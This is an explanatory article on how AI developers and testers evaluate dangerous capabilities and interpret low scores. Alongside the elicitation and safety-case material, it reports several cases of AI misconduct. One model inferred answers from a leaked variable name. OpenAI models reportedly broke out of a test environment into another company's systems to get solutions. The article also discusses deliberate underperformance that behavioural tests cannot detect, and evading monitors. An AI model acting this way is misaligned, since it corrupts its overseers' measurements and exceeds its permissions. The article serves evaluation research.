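# Recording evaluators' expectations, elicitation assumptions and untested areas in dangerous capability reports

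## What is a dangerous capability report, and which judgements does it rest on?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a document that accompanies the release. OpenAI and Anthropic call this document a system card, but it is also called a model card, model report or safety card. Outside organisations test some of the same models and publish their own evaluation reports.

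How to interpret the measurements in these documents, especially low scores, depends on three judgements the evaluators made: what result they expected, why they believed they had drawn out the model's full ability, and what they decided not to test. Readers often have to guess at all three.

Dangerous capability results are often published in model cards, a format older than the tests. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents describing a machine learning model's intended uses and its performance, for instance across different groups of people. From 2023 companies began to publish safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which promised tests for particular dangerous abilities and tighter safeguards if those abilities were found. Each company reported the results in its cards in its own way.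 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found no widely used standard for documenting these evaluations and proposed one, starting with chemical and biological question sets. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an Anthropic system card, the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, which leaves more to the evaluators' judgement than a fixed cut-off did.

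### From a score to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will strengthen its safeguards or take some other action. Developers describe these thresholds in words. OpenAI, for example, has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. Nobody can safely test for either ability directly, so evaluators choose proxy tests.

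OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows these steps. For the High level, OpenAI assumed that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so it chose four question sets about troubleshooting experiments. It set an "indicative threshold" for each based on the scores of human experts. On one set, 322 virology questions from the nonprofit SecureBio, 36 virologists had averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. After OpenAI adjusted for questions the model refused to answer, Astra passed the threshold on three of the four sets, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. For the Critical level, OpenAI used four prediction tasks in biological design. Astra fell short on all of them, and OpenAI concluded that High safeguards were enough. In cybersecurity, however, OpenAI judged that Astra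 had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so, and added protections for both the public release and its own internal use.

Some published tests do not inform such a decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that bear on a threshold from "additional informational assessments".

Anthropic relied more on expert opinion in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Specialists worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 stands for a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross CB-2,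 citing the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. It still applied the expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for the previous model.

### Who runs the tests, and what kinds there are

Developers run most evaluations themselves. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house and used outside testers for others. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and private evaluators such as SecureBio also test models before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get restricted access to the model, little information about it and not much time. For example, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio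 received access on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model.

These bodies differ in their interests as well as their access. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), says these differences explain why evaluators vary in what they disclose. It asks all evaluators to declare their relationship with the developer.

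The most common kind of test is the question set, or benchmark, like the virology questions above. Evaluators can run one quickly and compare the model's score with human experts' scores, though answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

Agent tasks, in which the model gets tools and has to carry out a job with many steps, come closer to real work. In ReproBAIT, one of SecureBio's tests, the model must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers alone. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task. In ExploitBench, one of the cybersecurity tests OpenAI used, the model has to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

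In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model and judge how good the help was. Anthropic's 0-to-4 ratings came from such an exercise. Ratings can differ a lot between experts. Two of the chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

The last main kind is the uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. Evaluators often assign participants to the two groups at random. Anthropic included two such trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. Many thresholds concern how much a model helps a person, so uplift trials are probably the closest match to what those thresholds describe. But they are slow and expensive, which is one reason evaluators rely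 on question sets.

### Four terms

Elicitation is everything evaluators do to draw out a model's best performance, including writing prompts, providing tools, fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen examples), allowing repeated attempts and giving it a larger computing budget. In ExploitBench, for example, the model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full credit.

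A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. A simple one lets the model run a piece of code, read the error message and try again.

A helpful-only model is a version without the safeguards that make a released model refuse harmful requests. SecureBio calls its equivalent "railfree". Evaluators use it because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A released model that refuses 90 of 100 questions on growing a virus may be able to answer them all, and evaluators would need the helpful-only version to find out.

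A rule-out result is one that people take as strong evidence that a model lacks a capability of concern. For example, a model given good tools and many attempts might still fail to answer the laboratory questions a novice would need answered.

Rule-out results depend most on these judgements. If a model writes a working attack during testing, the evaluators do not need to ask whether they tried hard enough to elicit the capability. But high scores can overstate what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model may have seen some of the historical flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different one it recalled from memory.

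### Three judgements in one sentence

An evaluation report might say, "The model scored 30% on the virology benchmark and does not cross the threshold." Real reports contain many similar statements. OpenAI wrote that Astra "scored below this threshold" on one of its protocol tests, with 41.36% against a threshold of 54%. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research.

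The evaluator prior is what the evaluators expected before they saw the result, ideally stated as a probability or a range. If the previous model scored 28% and the team expected something similar, a score of 30% fits their expectation. If they expected 60%, the same score is a surprise, and a careful team would check for a broken tool or a string of refusals before concluding anything. The invented sentence fits either case. The threshold doesn't show which case applies, because it marks the score at which concern begins, and that may be far from the score anyone expected. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts when it set thresholds for three of its new biology tests, but the survey informed a judgement about how much ability would matter, not a forecast of Astra's score.

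Expectations can also determine a verdict. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes it. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed because the model is generally more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had conservatively treated as passing. This expectation led to more safeguards, so if it was wrong, the result was some unnecessary caution.

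The elicitation assumption is the evaluators' judgement that their elicitation came close enough to what the model could do in the hands of the people they worry about. OpenAI called its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and added that further prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more. When a lower bound falls below a threshold, the model is also below it only if the capability that the test missed is smaller than the remaining gap. For example, one of OpenAI's four Critical biology tests asked the model to predict how well altered virus shells would package their contents. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, so it is below the threshold only if better elicitation would have added less than 0.072.

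Sometimes the assumption alone determines the conclusion. OpenAI's bar was 80% on a set of 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge. Astra refused many of the questions, and OpenAI published two scores for it. The score was 63.33%, below the bar, on the assumption that the model could not answer the questions it refused, and 90%, above the bar, on the assumption that it could have answered all of them correctly.

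A list of methods does not show that they were enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave half marks on this point to a company that had named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as its techniques. The company gave no evidence that these were comprehensive enough, and did not relate them to the effort an attacker might make.

An untested area is a capability, threat, model version or condition that the evaluators considered relevant but did not test. The definition excludes anything they never thought of, since they could not have listed it. The invented sentence mentions only one virology benchmark, so the reader cannot tell whether the team also considered chemistry or agent tasks and chose not to test them. Real omissions have various causes. OpenAI prioritized biology over chemistry because biological threats could be more severe, and used the biology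 results as indicators for the whole category. The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot that Anthropic considered representative, so their findings apply to the final model only to the extent that the two are alike. UK AISI examined whether Astra could escape monitoring, but had limited time and could not complete its agent tasks. It reported this and made no claim about whether the model evades monitors in practice.

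Elicitation and coverage are examples of what other sciences call researcher degrees of freedom, the choices in a study that can change its result. They also depend on the evaluators' prior expectations. Anthropic wrote that for models which do not push the frontier, it may omit uplift trials and other high-effort investigations because these are unlikely to change the risk assessment. This is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it means that an expectation determines what goes untested. If that expectation is wrong, nobody runs the trial that would have exposed the error. Unlike in the CB-1 case, the mistake would leave a danger unnoticed.

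### Disclosed, correct and safe

Disclosing a judgement is useful even if the judgement turns out to be wrong. A team might report that it expected the model to score 30% and considered its prompts adequate, and a month later another group might double the score with a better scaffold. The second group would then know which of the first team's beliefs was wrong. A team that explains nothing may have judged everything well, but its readers can rely only on its reputation.

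OpenAI's account of a protein test it was retiring is a good example of disclosing a flaw in a test. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". Publishing this gave readers a reason to put less weight on the test's scores, including Astra's 0.0%.

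The quality of a report is likewise separate from the safety of the model. McCaslin and colleagues' standard covers only the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluations or any conclusion about risk. A developer could report thoroughly on a very dangerous model or vaguely on a harmless one. Ranking models by the fullness of their system cards would therefore show which developers explain themselves, but not which models are dangerous. Astra has a long and detailed card, for example, but a reader would have to look at the results to learn that it had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

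## How do prior expectations and elicitation change what a low score means?

Evaluators can calculate how much a low score should reassure them with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. They need three probabilities. The prior, p, is the probability they assign, before the test, to the model having the capability. The sensitivity, s, is the probability that the test detects the capability if the model has it. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the test signals the capability if the model lacks it.

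Imagine 1,000 models, of which 300 have the capability, so p = 0.30. The test has s = 0.5 and f = 0.05. It detects 150 of the capable models and misses the other 150. Among the 700 models without the capability, it wrongly flags 35 and finds nothing in 665. The test therefore finds nothing in 815 models, and 150 of those, about 18%, are capable. The same count with letters in place of numbers gives the general formula:

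P(capable, given that the test found nothing) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of models that have the capability but that the test misses. The denominator adds the share that lack the capability and that the test correctly does not flag. Evaluators assess one model, not a thousand, so p is their degree of belief, but the arithmetic is the same.

With f fixed at 0.05, these are the chances that a model is capable after a clean result, meaning a test that found nothing:

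| Sensitivity | p = 0.05 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.9 | 0.6% | 4% | 14% |
| s = 0.5 | 3% | 18% | 44% |
| s = 0.2 | 4% | 27% | 56% |

A team might start with a 30% estimate that a model has a dangerous capability. A low score on a sensitive test reduces that estimate to 4%, while a low score on an insensitive test reduces it only to 27%. In the second case, the team has learned almost nothing. The prior matters as much as the test's sensitivity. Two teams could run the same test with s = 0.5, get the same low score and reasonably end at 3% and 18%, because they started with different estimates.

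The false-alarm rate, f, also matters, because a clean result multiplies the prior odds that a model is dangerous by (1 − s)/(1 − f), where s is the chance of detecting a dangerous model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this ratio to compare ways of attacking a model's safeguards. In a hypothetical example, one testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, while another succeeds against 90% and 85%. A single failure of the first is stronger evidence of safety than five failures of the second, because the second succeeds almost as often against acceptable models as against dangerous ones.

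### The elicitation assumption is a claim about sensitivity

Confusing prompts, missing tools and too few attempts all lower s. So when evaluators write that their elicitation was adequate, they are claiming that s is high, usually without giving a number. If they believe s is 0.9 and their scaffold has really brought it down to 0.2, they will think there is a 4% chance that the model is capable when they should think 27%. (The next section covers how much elicitation has changed results in practice.)

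Evaluators can estimate s with what Kaur calls a positive control, a reference model already known to have the capability. They run the same procedure on this model and count how often the capability appears. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the rate. The estimate applies to a new model only if that model responds to elicitation much as the reference model does.

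It fails if the new model hides what it can do. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that no evaluator who relies on behaviour alone can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Such a model sets off the test exactly as often as the weaker one would, so s equals f and the formula returns the prior unchanged. If the test has s = 0.9 against a capable model that hides nothing, a one in ten chance that a capable model would imitate a weaker one lowers the overall sensitivity to about 0.82 and raises the 4% in the table to 8%. Mahran's proof concerns what is possible in principle and does not establish that any particular model can manage the imitation.

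Sensitivity also depends on which adversaries the testers represent. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes testers as substitutes for real adversaries, so the testers need to be at least as good as those adversaries at getting dangerous work out of the model. Testers who meet that standard before release may not meet it later if scaffolds improve. Redwood Research thinks a developer that publishes its model's weights probably cannot find testers who match the whole machine learning research community. A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 for a lone novice this month could therefore have a much lower sensitivity for a skilled group next year.

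### Two tests with one scaffold

A second test makes up for low sensitivity only if it can catch what the first one missed. Take p = 0.30 again, with two tests that each have s = 0.5 and f = 0.05. If their errors are independent, both tests miss a capable model only a quarter of the time, and two clean results lower the probability that the model is capable to about 11%. But if both tests use the same weak scaffold, and whatever makes the model fail one makes it fail the other, the first clean result guarantees the second. The probability then stays at 18%, where it was after the first test.

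Most pairs of tests fall between these cases. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics to questions written from shared templates. With 25 questions per template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same group, a benchmark of 520 questions carries about as much information as 153 independent ones. When an expert adapts each prompt to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole session as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

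Statistical precision cannot make up for weak elicitation. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, but only for prompts of that kind and under that elicitation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, propose formally testing claims of absence against a maximum acceptable rate, which is more rigorous than just reporting that no harmful answers were observed. Evaluators would still have to justify their elicitation assumption separately.

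The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, raised the same question. Two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. The ships therefore had a 92% chance of detecting at least one beacon within range if the beacons survived or failed independently, and a 72% chance if they survived or failed together. The analysts used 77%, which made the wreckage less likely to be in the area the ships had covered but didn't rule it out. Because they doubted the beacons, they also drew a second map of where the wreckage might be, assuming neither beacon had worked.

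Searchers found the wreck in 2011 after a week, in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. That spot had a high probability on the second map, and the one beacon that investigators recovered and tested produced no signal. Because Stone and colleagues had recorded their assumption about the beacons as a number, they could change it and see how the result changed. Similarly, an evaluation team that records "both tests used the same scaffold" lets its readers consider how a different scaffold might change the result.

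### What an untested area does to the total

Suppose a model could enable harm through biology or chemistry. Before any testing, the evaluators think there is a 20% chance that it has the dangerous biological capability and a 10% chance that it has the chemical one. They treat the two as independent, so the chance that it has at least one is 28%.

They test only biology, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and find nothing. The biology figure falls to under 3%, but the chemistry figure is still 10%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 12%, mostly from chemistry, which nobody tested. A near-perfect biology test with s = 0.99 would only lower the total to about 10%. Keeping the original biology test and adding a mediocre chemistry test with s = 0.5 would lower it to 8% if both found nothing. A reader who sees only the biology result would probably guess that the remaining risk is much lower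 than 12%, and would not know that the easiest way to reduce it is to test chemistry.

Whether to treat two abilities as independent is also a judgement. When OpenAI let its biology results stand for chemistry too, it in effect assumed that the two abilities are correlated. If they are, a low biology score also lowers the chemistry figure, and skipping the chemistry tests matters less. The assumption may well be right, but readers need to know that the evaluators made it to judge the total.

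### Why high scores depend less on elicitation

If the test does signal the capability, the probability that the model has it is ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]. With p = 0.30 and f = 0.05, that is 89% when s = 0.9 and 81% when s = 0.5. Weak elicitation therefore makes a detection less likely but only slightly weakens it as evidence. A higher false-alarm rate weakens it much more. With s still at 0.5, raising f from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the probability from 81% to 52%.

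Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, build this asymmetry into a model in which test sensitivity varies with the severity of the danger. They estimate a system's danger as the most severe level that any test has detected. They assume no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high, and it falls further below the true level if systems advance into levels that the tests cover poorly.

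Real tests sometimes give false alarms, because a high score is evidence of danger only if the test represents real harm, and some tests represent it poorly. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators have measured hacking ability with puzzles from a student security competition, some of which need little knowledge of security. One asks for a standard search algorithm to get through a maze. A model could do well on these without being any help to an attacker. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more broadly that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but that it is unclear how far that ability carries over to other settings.

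The other assumption is that the model did not get the answers from somewhere else. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that wrote out a command and its correct output, including the hidden text it was supposed to find, without ever running the command. It had evidently seen the puzzle in training. Models can also obtain answers during the test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts a case in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems to get the solutions. A score obtained this way is worthless as a measure of the intended task, though the break-in is strong evidence of hacking ability.

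### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Nuclear, aviation and railway companies have long written them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI and named one kind of argument the inability argument, which holds that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. It has six premises:

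- A red team has identified the ways that users or the AI system itself could cause unacceptable harm.
- It has designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
- The system will go on failing as it learns or as people modify it during deployment.
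- The red team is good enough, compared with real users and the system itself, at finding harmful strategies.

Only the premise that the system fails the tasks is a test result. The premises about fine-tuning and later modification concern elicitation, and those about the red team's strategies concern coverage. Clymer and colleagues expect red teams to miss some strategies and some better scaffolds, so they recommend a margin of safety in which the system also fails much easier versions of the tasks. Better elicitation would then have to improve the system's performance a great deal to change the conclusion.

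Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, make such an argument for cyberattacks. They start from a concrete threat, such as a person without security expertise using the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. They then choose hacking exercises as proxy tasks and set out how to run and score them. "No underelicitation" is a separate claim in their argument, and they consider two ways it could fail, too little effort by the evaluators and deliberate underperformance by the model. They claim that these two cover all the important causes but label this an assumption without evidence, so a critic who can think of another cause can see which step to challenge.

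In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to require developers to publish and defend their assumptions that they considered every relevant threat, that the proxy tasks are valid and that elicitation was adequate. They argue that without this defence, nobody should draw conclusions about a model beyond the specific tests it took. In their view, failing a proxy task is reassuring only if doing the dangerous task requires the ability to do the proxy. This condition might not hold, because a model might find a route to the dangerous task that avoids the proxy.

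None of these lists includes what the evaluators expected. Goemans and colleagues come closest when they note that their claims are either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities to them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, on a small, seven-component part of the cyber argument. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in every component. At 90% each, the product would be only 48%, so a long inability argument can be quite weak even when every step looks solid. Multiplying assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them, so a case with several separate lines of support could do better.

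Developers will also have fewer occasions to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on this inability argument, but that models would later cross the thresholds and developers would have to argue that safeguards work. OpenAI could still make an inability argument for GPT-6 Astra about its Critical threshold in biology, but not about the one in cybersecurity.

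### If nobody knows p or s

These numbers can be criticised as made up, because no one has a record of past models from which to estimate a prior, and few teams have measured their sensitivity. Goemans and colleagues chose a threshold in words because a number would have suggested a rigour that the field did not have. This is a good reason not to publish a single figure such as 18% as though someone had measured it, but it is a much weaker objection to ranges.

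People who disagree about the prior p and the sensitivity s can still agree on what a clean result implies for given values of each. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the chance that it has the capability is below 5%. After a clean result, a reader whose prior is 5% accepts release at all three sensitivities in the table, and a reader whose prior is 60% rejects it at all three, so neither needs to settle how good the elicitation was. For a reader whose prior is 30%, the decision depends on whether s is above about 0.88, so this reader should ask for a positive control first.

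Kaur derives the limit from how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If it is a hundred times worse, the developer should release only when the probability that the model is dangerous is below about 1%. The reader with a prior of 30% would need a test with s of about 0.98, and the reader with a prior of 5% would need about 0.82.

Evaluators can also run the calculation backwards, starting from a conclusion and finding which priors would lead to it. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 applied it to extrasensory perception, a subject on which believers and sceptics would never agree on a prior. This let each side see which prior it had to defend. Some statisticians object that the method lets people pick whatever prior produces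 the answer they want, which is true, but people have to disclose the prior they pick.

With the 5% limit and f = 0.05, a clean result from a test with s = 0.9 justifies release if the prior probability of the capability was below 33%. With s = 0.5, the prior had to be below 9%. A developer that releases a model based on the weaker test is therefore acting as if it had thought the capability unlikely from the start. Readers can compare that assumption with how close the previous model came to having the capability.

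## How much can better elicitation change a result, and when is it enough?

Cases where people measured the same ability with weaker and then stronger elicitation show that assuming a test has high sensitivity is risky.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare such improvements. They reviewed techniques for enhancing finished models and estimated how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. Most techniques matched the effect of increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Newer experiments, many of them on hacking tasks, directly measure how much such techniques change scores.

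### More tokens and more attempts

Evaluators always limit a model's time, money, turns or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A model that is close to a solution when it reaches the limit gets the same zero as one that made no progress.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget on private hacking tasks. AISI's limit was 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Runs at the 50 million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so many attackers could afford them.

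AISI later expressed the effect as a change in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a token cap cuts off the hardest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

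AISI still uses the 2.5 million cap for some published results. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that recent models succeed too often without the cap for AISI to calculate a horizon, and that a fixed cap keeps models comparable over time. It also acknowledges that the cap and a simple scaffold understate what the models can do. The cap is a sensible choice for tracking a trend, but a reader who took the resulting horizon as the limit of a model's ability would badly underestimate the model.

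A larger budget does not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They raised the token limits and let the models submit new answers after the first. In half the runs the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it did not. These are the average gains, in percentage points:

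| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from extra tokens | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
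| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they cannot be added. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, and the two HealthBench figures use different scoring scales. The study also credited each model with its best submission, which favors models that replace a good answer with a worse one, as often happened on HealthBench.

Evaluators can also restart the task several times. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), success on three sets of hacking puzzles rose substantially between one attempt and ten, but each extra attempt added less than the one before.

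### Tools, prompts, training and refusals

A scaffold can matter more than anything else, because a model without the right tools may be unable to start. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives examples. Meta had reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory attack in its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Google's Project Zero raised them to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, the published success rate for GPT-4o was up to 40%. A team at Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of elicitation.

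Prompts can correct a model's bad habits. One entrant in a hacking competition that Petrov and Volkov organised spent 17 hours adapting existing agents. In most of his prompt changes, he told the model to inspect each challenge before choosing a strategy, to avoid guessing the answer from the wording, and to prefer certain tools. His agent solved 19 of 20 challenges, as many as one whose developers had spent about 500 hours on it. But a prompt that works for one model may not suit another, so evaluators who give every model the same prompt may not elicit them equally well.

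Fine-tuning changes the model itself and can teach it to use a tool properly or to apply knowledge that it rarely shows when prompted. Wei and colleagues included it in a study of what an attacker could do with eight hours on a single high-end GPU, an openly available model and no outside help. The attacker could train the model on its own successful solutions, have it rewrite its prompts or workflow, or run it for longer. Within that budget, the success rate on InterCode-CTF could rise by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The study used a 32-billion-parameter model and 36 test puzzles, so the exact figure may not carry over to frontier models.

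Removing refusals, as in the helpful-only versions described earlier, can raise a score without making the model more capable. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused 10% of the time, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30% of attempts. AISI now turns such safeguards off for some tests. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI notes that this result does not describe how the models perform with those safeguards on.

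### AISI's protocol

AISI has turned its experience into a checklist for its own researchers, which it described in July 2025 in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on AISI's work and adds detail for outside evaluators. The Network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. Put in working order, the two documents amount to these steps:

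1. Measure a baseline score with a plain setup, decide how to analyse the results, and run a pilot.
2. Divide the tasks into three separate sets. The Network suggests two to five tasks for free exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.
3. Improve the prompts, tools and scaffold on the tuning set, and fix egregious failures.
4. Read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, to find out why the model failed.
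5. Freeze the setup and run it on the final set, which nobody has looked at during tuning, with several runs per task.
6. Record what worked and what did not. The Network asks for every change, the reason for it and its effect, along with the discarded settings, the reasoning effort, the company serving the model and whether safeguards were on.

A separate final set matters because evaluators who tune on the tasks they report can fit the setup to those tasks, and the score then overstates how well the model would do on new ones. But splitting the tasks this way makes the final score less precise. If 25 of 100 tasks remain for the final test, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, since a team with thousands of tasks would not need to use most of them for tuning.

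Evaluators read transcripts to find spurious failures, which come from something other than a lack of ability, such as broken tools. AISI found other causes in its hacking transcripts. Two agents called a tool on fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every turn. Several gave up easily on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said something like the task was impossible with the information provided.

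Such failures can greatly distort results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from a benchmark in which agents handle airline customers' requests. It concludes that evaluators had under-elicited performance by nearly 50%, when a task counts only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts.

Nobody can read thousands of novel-length transcripts in full, so *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling. The suggested samples include runs that barely passed or failed, tasks with very different results across attempts, and tasks on which the evaluators expected the model to succeed. Evaluators can select this last group only if they had formed expectations about the tasks.

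In its protocol, AISI asks researchers to share negative results with colleagues so that they don't repeat each other's work. This rule covers internal records, so AISI can follow it without publishing any of them. AISI also asks researchers to try every prompting technique that could improve performance, which is difficult to verify because someone can always think of another prompt.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently give good justifications for many of the assumptions behind their evaluations. Evaluators could make several arguments that their elicitation was adequate, but each is incomplete.

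### The score has stopped rising

If a model does no better with twice the budget, evaluators might conclude that they have reached its limit. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets" on this principle, and would raise the budget until further increases no longer help the model complete harder tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues give a working definition of a plateau. If y is the score, they calculate the growth rate at the cap as

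g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

and count the curve as flat if g is below one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.30, the score must have risen by less than 0.30 points over the last doubling. By this definition, none of the ten models that AISI ran on its 71 short hacking tasks had levelled off at 50 million tokens. Their scores are therefore lower bounds, and no plateau argument is available for them.

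Small samples make the definition fragile. With 71 tasks and five runs each, a curve counts as flat if the last doubling adds one success (0.28 percentage points) but as rising if it adds two (0.56). McFadyen and colleagues present the cut-off as a descriptive convention, and evaluators would need many more runs to base a safety claim on it.

A genuine plateau may also come from the setup rather than the model. A time limit, a cap on turns or a scaffold that loses track of earlier work can stop a score from rising while tokens remain. In the HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro rows of the table, adding tokens alone brought almost no improvement, but letting the models revise their answers made a large difference. An evaluator who only added tokens might have stopped too early. A plateau is therefore much more convincing if the evaluators varied several parts of the elicitation and the score stayed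 flat each time.

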